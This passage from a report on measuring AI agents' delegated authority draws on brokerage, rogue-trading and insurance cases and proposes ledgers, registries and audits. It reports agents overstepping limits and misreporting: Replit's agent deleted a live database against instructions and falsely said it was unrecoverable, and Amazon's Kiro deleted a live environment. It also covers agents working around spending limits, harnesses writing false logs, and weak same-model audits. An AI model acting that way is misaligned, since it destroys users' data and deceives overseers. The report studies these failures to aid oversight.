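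Brokers can also divide a customer's credit limit among exchanges. A customer with $1 million of credit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each, but the broker can't raise the limit at one exchange just because the customer has unused credit at another. This works like the quotas that kept Heng's teams of agents within their budgets.

The broker must control the limits itself. The SEC wouldn't let customers run these checks, because a customer would then be "policing itself". The same reasoning applies to an agent with write access to the system that stores its spending limit.

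According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the rule applies whether a person or a computer creates the order. A broker that uses several separate control systems has to coordinate them.

Knight believed it complied with the rule. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Their written description at first left out one of the firm's main trading groups, and it left out another important desk until July 2012. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. Because of a drafting error, it said that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. A company's signed statement of its agents' authority could easily have similar gaps, especially if the company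 checks only the controls it already knows about.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case under the rule. Brokers still make related mistakes, even though every order has a price and the law has required a total for 15 years. On its *Market Access Rule* page, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes firms that rely on several stand-alone systems and don't consider their controls "in the aggregate". It also criticizes weak procedures for returning limits to normal after a temporary increase. FINRA doesn't say how common these faults are.

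### A €49 billion position behind a €125 million limit

If Knight had subtracted its sales from its purchases, it would have reported a net position of only $350 million. Traders often have good reason to look at net figures, because a bank that buys and sells the same share index loses on one side roughly what it gains on the other.

Jérôme Kerviel traded for the French bank Société Générale, on a desk with a net limit of €125 million. In the first 18 days of January 2008, he bet €49 billion on rising share indexes, 392 times the desk's limit. The bank discovered the position on January 20 and sold it over three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. Kerviel had also hidden €1.5 billion of profit from 2007, which reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

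*Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's internal investigation, found that Kerviel's manager had satisfactorily checked the desk's net position against its limit. The check failed because Kerviel had entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel the real ones. The investigators found 947 fictitious trades.

In a simplified version, a trader buys €49 billion of index contracts and records a fictitious sale of the same amount:

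Net position: €49 billion − €49 billion = €0

Gross position: €49 billion + €49 billion = €98 billion

A gross limit would have been much harder to evade in this way, because every fictitious trade would have increased the total.

The bank's true net position was also about €49 billion, so the net limit would have worked if the records had been accurate, although the case is often used as a warning against watching net positions. A net figure is only as reliable as the offsets subtracted to reach it, which is a problem for any measure of maximum exposure. If the distributor's reordering agent could record a refund that never arrived, it could lower its own running total and keep spending.

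Kerviel had that kind of write access. According to the French banking regulator's decision, published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), traders on his desk had very wide rights to create, change and delete trades in the bank's system. The bank was already removing such rights elsewhere but didn't plan to do so on this desk until later in 2008.

The regulator reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million. The bank had argued that net limits were suitable for monitoring market risk, the risk that prices move against it. The regulator accepted that net limits could serve this purpose but said they couldn't identify very large transactions that committed the bank. The desk had no limits on gross positions or on positions within a single day. It had also exceeded its limits so often that they worked more as warnings than as limits.

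One of those warnings shows how little they revealed. In October 2007, the bank's risk department reported by email that the desk was €10 million over its limit because of three shareholdings. Kerviel himself replied and confirmed the breach. A week later, his hidden position stood at €30 billion.

The internal investigation blamed much of the failure on weak supervision by Kerviel's manager. It found that control staff had mostly followed their procedures, but that nobody had a procedure for checking positions with a high nominal value (the full face value of the contracts). The regulator concluded that the weaknesses went beyond repeated mistakes by individuals. Its conclusion probably deserves more weight, because a bank investigating itself has some reason to prefer blaming a manager.

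In October 2010, European bank supervisors published guidelines against rogue trading. MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010) summarizes them as requiring banks to set and enforce limits on the value each trader can buy and sell. One of the 17 principles dealt with monitoring nominal values, according to a document from the EBA, the EU's banking authority. Most commenters supported the aims, though some found the criteria and examples too prescriptive.

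### Counting premiums when an outsider sells the policies

Insurers often let other firms make commitments for them. At Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, an underwriter can authorize an outside firm called a coverholder to issue policies in the underwriter's name. The agreement sets out which risks the coverholder may accept, the most it may insure under one policy, and the total premiums it may take in over the period. The coverholder regularly, often monthly, sends the underwriter lists of the policies it has sold and the claims on them.

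This is a fairly complete system for delegated authority, but the premium limit measures income and not exposure. Suppose a coverholder may collect $5 million in premiums and sells policies that each provide $1 million of cover for $10,000. It can sell 500 of them:

500 × $1 million = $500 million of cover

If an AI agent selling insurance halves its price to $5,000 per policy, it can sell 1,000 policies and commit the underwriter to $1 billion of cover without exceeding its premium limit. The underwriter would have to add up the cover to notice. A limit on the number of refunds an agent may issue has the same weakness, because it doesn't control the size of each refund.

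Monthly reports are also slow. An underwriter might learn of a coverholder's mistake several weeks after it happens. That delay may be acceptable when people sell policies one at a time, but it would be much too long for an agent that can issue hundreds in an hour.

### Cover that no policy mentioned

Unlike Knight and Société Générale, insurers had many delegates who each stayed within a proper limit but were dangerous together. The danger came from what insurers call "silent" cyber cover. Many property policies covered damage from almost any cause and didn't say whether a cyberattack counted. Each policy could look reasonable by itself, but one piece of malware could lead to claims on thousands of them at once.

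In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that the policies excluded acts of war, but in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion didn't apply.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority told insurers in 2017 to identify and manage silent cyber risk as well as the cyber cover they sold openly. In 2019, Lloyd's told its underwriters to state clearly whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. The requirement applied to property damage policies from January 2020 and to other types of policy later.

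Insurers had to specify which policies covered a cyberattack before they could calculate their total exposure to one, though specifying the cover didn't itself produce the total. Where a policy excluded the loss, the customer still had to pay for it. Companies have a similar problem when a list of permissions doesn't show whether "edit supplier records" includes changing bank details.

Insurers have started to do the same for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and certain other harms to outsiders, such as defamation. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all of these harms when they arise from generative AI, while a narrower one keeps cover for injury and property damage.

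Suppose the distributor's agent wrongly tells several customers by email that a supplier is bankrupt. If the supplier sued for defamation, an ordinary general liability policy might pay, but a policy with either of these exclusions probably wouldn't. The exclusions would matter little for the $180,000 that the distributor lost to a thief, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a company's own stolen money. A company therefore has to read the exclusions before it subtracts expected insurance payments from its residual loss. Pricing insurance from an agent's record of actions, as Xu and colleagues propose, helps only if the policy covers what the agent did.

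### What the 63 budget overruns show

Khan's catalog of agents that overran their budgets for running AI models records much smaller losses than these. The largest was about $2,150, for one user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code.

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan kept the 110 of 167 possible cases that had enough detail, and classed 63 of them as confirmed overruns. Most of the others were gaps that developers had acknowledged or requests for budget features. A second person labeled the cases independently and agreed with the first on about 89% of the labels, but they agreed much less often about causes.

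Repeated retries were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 cases. In another 22, the main problem was that people couldn't properly see what the agent was costing. The software had no adequate overall budget in 12 cases, and in 11 an agent passed work to several others. Those 11 are most like the card account, where separate limits let agents overspend together. If the labels are roughly right, that problem accounts for only about a tenth of the catalog.

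Some users had relied on limiting the number of steps an agent could take. Khan tested such limits against a spending cap of about half a cent and found overshoots of up to 1,395% of the cap, because some steps cost far more than others. The sums were tiny, but a company that limits its agents' purchases by number rather than value would have the same problem.

Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, and left out private products, small projects and reports in languages other than English. To test whether selecting for complaints biased the results, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without looking for cost complaints, and found possible cases in 12. But only one person labeled that sample, and a project counts the same whether it has one complaint or a hundred.

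Khan also found no case of anyone stopping an overrun before a user had paid for it. That is almost inevitable in a study based on complaints, since people rarely complain about money they didn't lose.

### Agents with too much write access

The catalog covers spending, but some of the best-known accidents with agents involve write access. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would automatically separate test and live databases.

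Lemkin's agent could already reach the live data through its ordinary access, whereas the agent at PocketOS needed to find a stray token. Someone reviewing a register of its permissions could have spotted the danger in advance by asking whether an agent writing software needed to be able to delete customers' records.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. According to press reports, the agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and a service that customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours in one region. Amazon called this user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. Amazon may be right, but its explanation supports measuring effective authority, since the agent could do whatever the engineer's permissions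 allowed.

### How far the older cases carry over

Rule 15c3-5 suits an agent's purchases better than its other powers. Every order a broker sends has a price and passes through a system the broker controls, so software can add the order to a running total and reject it if the total would exceed a limit. A company could limit purchases in much the same way by sending them all through a shared ledger. Nothing similar exists for deleting a database or making a promise by email, which may have neither a price nor a single point of control.

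Agents may also try to work around a limit, whereas Knight's router just repeated one mistake. An agent that can't pay by card might try a bank transfer or look for another credential, so a limit on one channel protects less against an agent than against ordinary faulty software.

Société Générale's experience is relevant to AI agents even though Kerviel deceived the bank on purpose, because an agent could enter a false offset without meaning to deceive anyone. It could misread a document, or an attacker could give it a forged refund notice. Segregation of duties would help in each case by keeping whoever spends the money from changing the records that reduce the total.

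Silent cyber cover is probably the closest match for a company with many agents, because a shared cause made small grants of authority dangerous in combination. For agents, that cause could be a shared model or credential.

All of these cases are famous because they went badly. Regulators don't publish orders about brokers whose separate limits happened to be enough, so the cases can't show how often a missing total leads to a large loss. They are better evidence of how large the loss can be. Knight, for example, lost 230 times the limit on the account where the trades accumulated.

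## What a statement of delegated authority would contain

A company could put most of what it knows about its agents' authority on one page. The sample below is original to this report, not an existing standard. It uses the company from the card-account example. The company's four agents have limits that add up to $150,000, but together they can spend only $90,000 a month because two sub-agents draw on the lead agent's balance. The entries for write access and for granting access are illustrative.

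| November 2026 | Gross authority | Overlaps removed | Maximum exposure for the month | Estimated residual loss | Share enforced by a shared ledger | Not yet inventoried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $150,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $22,500 to $90,000 | 56% | One payment token, limit unknown |
| Write access | 14 permissions | 5 | 9 (1 critical, 3 serious, 5 minor) | Not priced | None | Two service accounts |
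| Power to grant access | 4 permissions | 1 | 3 (1 critical, 2 serious) | Not priced | None | One agent's default settings |

The residual loss on spending is a range because it depends on what goes wrong. If the agents buy too much and the company gets back 75% of the price, the rate Mohammadi assumed, it loses $22,500. If a thief takes over all four agents, it may lose the full $90,000. The estimate has its own column for the same reason that ASC 460 forbids companies to subtract expected recoveries from a guarantee's maximum.

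The payment software checks spending by the lead agent and its sub-agents against one running balance, so this shared ledger covers $50,000 of the $90,000, or about 56%. The separate agent has only its own limit. If it passed copies of that limit to sub-agents, their total spending could exceed it.

The statement reports write access as a count because nobody has put a monetary value on it. Permission to change one system counts once, no matter how many agents hold it. The company calls a permission critical if misuse could cause irreversible harm, serious if a specialist would need more than a day to repair the damage, and minor if ordinary staff could repair it the same day. The critical write permission in the sample lets the lead agent delete the customer database and its backups.

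The power to grant access needs a separate row because an agent that can issue credentials can expand the authority measured in every other row after the company has completed the statement. People who configure agents have a similar power. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) recommends tracking that power as strictly as any other high-stakes authority. If a company audits its human approvals but leaves agents' settings to vendors and individual engineers, the risk shifts to those settings, which its controls don't cover.

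Reading data fits none of the table's rows, so the statement would include a note under the table that three of the agents can read 200,000 customer records through one credential. A second note would make clear that the $90,000 maximum covers only the authority the company has found.

### Where each figure would come from

Finance would supply the spending limits from its card accounts and payment software, and IT would supply the permissions from the lists it extracts for access reviews. Neither source shows which limits or permissions overlap, so staff would have to label each limit with the balance it draws on and each permission with the system it applies to. They could test the spending labels by having two sub-agents try to spend the same money in a test account.

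Finance could estimate the residual loss from its history of refunds, returned goods and recovered payments. To help sort write permissions by severity, IT could restore a system from its backup and time how long that takes. The ledger's settings would show which agents it covers, and its list of refused payments would show that it works.

The last column is the hardest to fill. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that an organization must start with an inventory of its agents and their owners, but an inventory doesn't show what its author left out. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose checking the inventory against the records of the system that issues logins, the store that holds passwords and keys, and the gateway through which software reaches other systems. Suppose those records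 show nine credentials in use and the inventory accounts for only six. The other three are the payment token and the two service accounts in the sample.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it excluded. They cite a provider of verification tools that surveyed 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those, the tool had stopped at exactly its size limit. A digital signature on such a record would be genuine but would cover only the part the tool had read.

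### One record for people and agents

The statement would be much easier to prepare if a company kept all its limits in one place. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a record for payments. They are executives at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software.

The record lists who may act for the company, for what purpose and within what limits, in the same way for people and agents. In the example, Acme Corp lets its finance director, Jane, approve supplier payments of up to $100,000 each, with a second approver above $25,000. Jane authorizes a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can't pass this authority on. It can prepare larger payments, but people have to approve them.

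Before each payment, the system checks the current limits, reserves the money and issues a single-use credential for that exact payment. The reservations work as a shared ledger, so Acme could report that a shared ledger enforces the agent's whole $25,000.

If Acme added its staff to the statement, Jane's entry would look worse than the agent's because it would read "no total limit". Her limit applies to each payment, and she has no monthly cap in the example.

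When someone changes a limit, the system adds a new entry and keeps the old one. An auditor could then work out what an agent was allowed to do on any past date, and would notice if someone temporarily lowered a limit at year-end.

Blackburn and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the intersection of all the constraints on it. If Jane may pay up to $100,000, the agent may pay up to $5,000, and the month's budget has $3,000 left, the agent can pay up to $3,000. This limit covers only payments made through their system, so it would not account for a stray credential like the one at PocketOS.

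The design might have saved the distributor its $180,000. It requires a person to approve any payment to a changed bank account, so the first invoice would have waited for approval. That person might still have believed the thief's email, and Blackburn and colleagues list this kind of deception among the remaining risks. They present no test results for the design. Most of its detail concerns payments, so it would fill the spending row much better than the other two rows.

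### A public registry of permissions

Suppliers and customers can't see a company's internal record. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a public one. AI agents would act through "A-corps", a new kind of legal entity owned by people and run by AI systems. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A national registry would list each A-corp, its owners and its public keys, codes that let anyone check a digital signature.

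The registry could also list what each agent may do. For example, an agent might have permission to trade one class of asset in one market until a set date, and to commit its A-corp to no more than $10,000. A supplier would check an order's signature and the agent's limits in a fraction of a second, and an order beyond those limits would fail, as a card payment does when it exceeds the cardholder's limit. At present, a company representative's authority may depend on what the company told that person in private.

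A public limit on each deal doesn't cap the total an agent can commit. If the $10,000 cap applied per deal, 50 suppliers could each correctly accept a $10,000 order, and the A-corp would owe $500,000. The registry would need to keep a running balance to prevent this. Public limits also work only when an outsider is there to check them, so they wouldn't stop an agent from deleting its own company's database.

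Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough companies would register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its registration beforehand. Some agents will lie about who they represent, money launderers prefer not to know, and even honest businesses may avoid the cost of checking. They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public. A statement of delegated authority requires much less, because a company could publish signed limits for its existing agents without any new kind of legal entity.

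### How an auditor could check the statement

Tamper-evident logs, which companies often offer as proof that their records are reliable, can show that nobody has altered the records but not that the records are complete.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each agent under a responsible person or company and check its actions against machine-readable legal terms. In a hash-linked log like AULA's, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing or removing an old entry breaks the chain, but the chain stays intact if an action was never logged. To show that the log is complete, a company has to send every external action through an enforcement point that records the action before allowing it. The auditor can then test whether an agent can bypass that point.

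*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a chain of fingerprints can prove. The researchers made the software that runs a coding agent write false records in 28 runs. The software left out the model's reply in half of them and added a sentence the model never produced in the other half. The chain passed its check every time. They also kept a ledger outside that kind of software and compared it with another set of records. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

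These results concern logs of coding sessions, but the statement's list of permissions has the same weakness, because nothing in the register shows that an unregistered token is missing. The card issuer's records are valuable here because the company doesn't write them. Heavy use could cause further omissions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats keeping a ledger complete under real load as a separate problem from protecting it against changes. A price alert that sets off many agents at once would be a hard test of whether the ledger stays complete.

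An auditor also needs a claim precise enough to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires a claim to specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. "Our agents are under control" specifies none of these. The spending figure in the sample could be restated as: "Under version 3 of the spending policy, the four registered agents could not charge more than $90,000 to the card account from November 1 to 30, 2026." The payment software would provide records of its settings and every change to them, and the card issuer would provide records of the charges.

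Charges of $95,000 by the four agents would disprove this claim, but charges of $20,000 wouldn't prove it, because the agents may never have tried to spend more. The auditor would need evidence that the settings stayed the same all month, that the software refused test purchases above the limit, and that the agents had no other way to charge the card. If the company had lost a week of the settings history, then under Zhao's method the auditor would report that the claim was undecidable and name the missing record.

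Blycha and colleagues suggest using ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, to check whether an AI system keeps to its mandate. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would be a weaker substitute because that standard covers how a company governs its AI, not what a particular agent can do.

#### When the auditor uses an agent too

An auditor may use AI agents to check the statement. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the independence of such an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets a 0 if the auditor runs the company's model and relies on what the company's agents report about themselves.

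The researchers calculated what this could mean for an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. In their model, the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed, and the team reports 60% of what it catches:

9.9% × 60% ≈ 5.9%

That figure applies to the two kinds of fault that are visible in ordinary logs. The team finds no faults of the other two kinds, which include an operator rewriting the log. An internal team with unrelated technology and well-protected evidence finds at least 51.6% of the faults of every kind, while an outside firm that uses the company's model family finds as little as 8.9% of the faults of some kinds.

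Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these inputs rather than measuring them. When they tried other values, the 5.9% estimate ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation is still a good reason to check the statement with a different model, which may be cheaper than hiring an outside firm and, on these assumptions, is more effective. They also propose that the audit opinion be signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it.

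### Three audiences

One version of the statement wouldn't suit everyone. Executives use a summary of an agent to see who owns it and how risky it is, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, while security staff need the details in order to restrict it. Outsiders also differ in what they have a right to know. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) describes a system that gives regulators, auditors, shareholders and business partners different "visibility tiers" based on their legal and contractual rights. A company could divide the statement in a similar way:

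| Audience | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The full table, with agents, systems and owners named | Every month |
| Insurers and regulators, in confidence | The full table, with exposure by model provider | Every year and after major changes |
| Public | Company-wide totals, method and audit opinion | Every year, after a delay |

The board has the strongest claim to the details because it can order changes, and it may also need them for its own protection. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors whose register omits the company's agents can't show that they considered the risks. They cite a March 2026 Australian judgment that two senior executives of Star Entertainment breached their duties, partly by failing to tell the board about risks. The court dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors.

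Insurers need the figures because many of them may already cover agents without pricing the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market, but the report's contributors also include researchers and established insurers.

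Trout and colleagues argue that past claims are a poor guide to prices because agents change too quickly. They want standard application forms, a rating schedule for agents, and insurers that track their exposure across all their customers. The statement could be part of the application form. Exposure by model provider would be especially useful, because three providers account for over 80% of deployments. If an insurer had 400 customers like the sample company and one bad update affected them all, the customers' combined exposure to unwanted spending could reach:

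400 × $90,000 = $36 million

Regulators could use the same breakdown to look for concentrations across the market. Trout and colleagues also want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, as an SEC rule does for cyberattacks.

Securities regulators already have rules on figures that companies publish outside their accounts. A company must label and define such a figure, reconcile it to the nearest official figure and give it no more prominence than the official one. Blycha and colleagues expect those rules to apply to valuations of AI systems. The rules may not cover a measure of authority, but their format would suit the public version of the statement. If the sample company's agents spent $32,000 in November, the company could show that amount in its accounts and the other $58,000 as unused authority.

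### Objections to the statement

The public version of the statement would name no agents, systems or credentials, which should ease any worry among security staff that it would guide attackers. A thief who has already taken over an agent wouldn't need the statement, because he could test the agent's permissions directly. Blackburn and colleagues apply a similar rule of minimum disclosure to payments, under which the other party receives a decision and the proof it needs but not the private data behind them. Publishing totals is still risky for a small company. If it has only one agent, a thief could use a published monthly limit of $25,000 to decide how large to make a fake invoice. Such a company should probably give the figure only to its board and insurer. Any company should keep its list of unexamined accounts confidential but say publicly that its inventory is incomplete.

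Accountants might object that exact dollar figures suggest more certainty than the company has. The $90,000 is exact because software enforces it, but the residual loss is a guess, so the sample gives a range. When Ghanem and Al-Bander moderately changed their model's assumptions, the ranking of different audits mostly held, but the percentages changed a great deal. Severity levels are likewise safer than invented prices, because people may agree that losing the database is worse than losing a calendar without agreeing on what either costs. Where the company can't estimate a figure, it should explain why.

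Immaterial detail could also overwhelm investors. Few of them want to read about 14 permissions, and the public version would leave that detail out. But it should not leave out every small agent, because small limits can add up to a material total. Blycha and colleagues see a similar problem in accounting for the cost of building agents. Each agent may fall below the threshold for recording it as an asset, so they suggest grouping agents that share a model. A company should likewise apply any threshold to the group's total.

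A company could lower its figures without changing what its agents can do. It might rename an agent "workflow automation", downgrade a permission from critical to serious, or add an approval button that staff click without reading. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge a version of this problem in their own scale, where splitting or merging the levels for one question can change the same audit's grade. The best protection is to keep the definitions stable, apply any new ones to last year's figures as well, and list each reclassification separately. If the sample company reclassified its separate agent as automation, its spending exposure would fall from $90,000 to $50,000, and the statement would have to attribute all $40,000 of the reduction to relabelling rather than lower limits. An auditor could also ask the card issuer which software still had access to the account.

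The hardest objection to answer is that a large total is a poor guide to the likely loss. Mohammadi points out that a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract lead to very different losses after the company recovers what it can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines expected harm as the product of the probability of failure, exposure, the authority to act and how far the failure spreads. The statement helps with exposure and authority but doesn't include the probability of failure.

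A company that has an estimate of the probability can add it. If there is a 0.5% chance that a thief takes over all four agents in a given month and spends everything, the expected loss is:

$90,000 × 0.5% = $450

An insurer might start from the $450 when setting a price, but a finance director who wants to know whether the company could survive the theft needs the $90,000. A fixed percentage, like the conversion factors for undrawn credit lines, would not help either of them.
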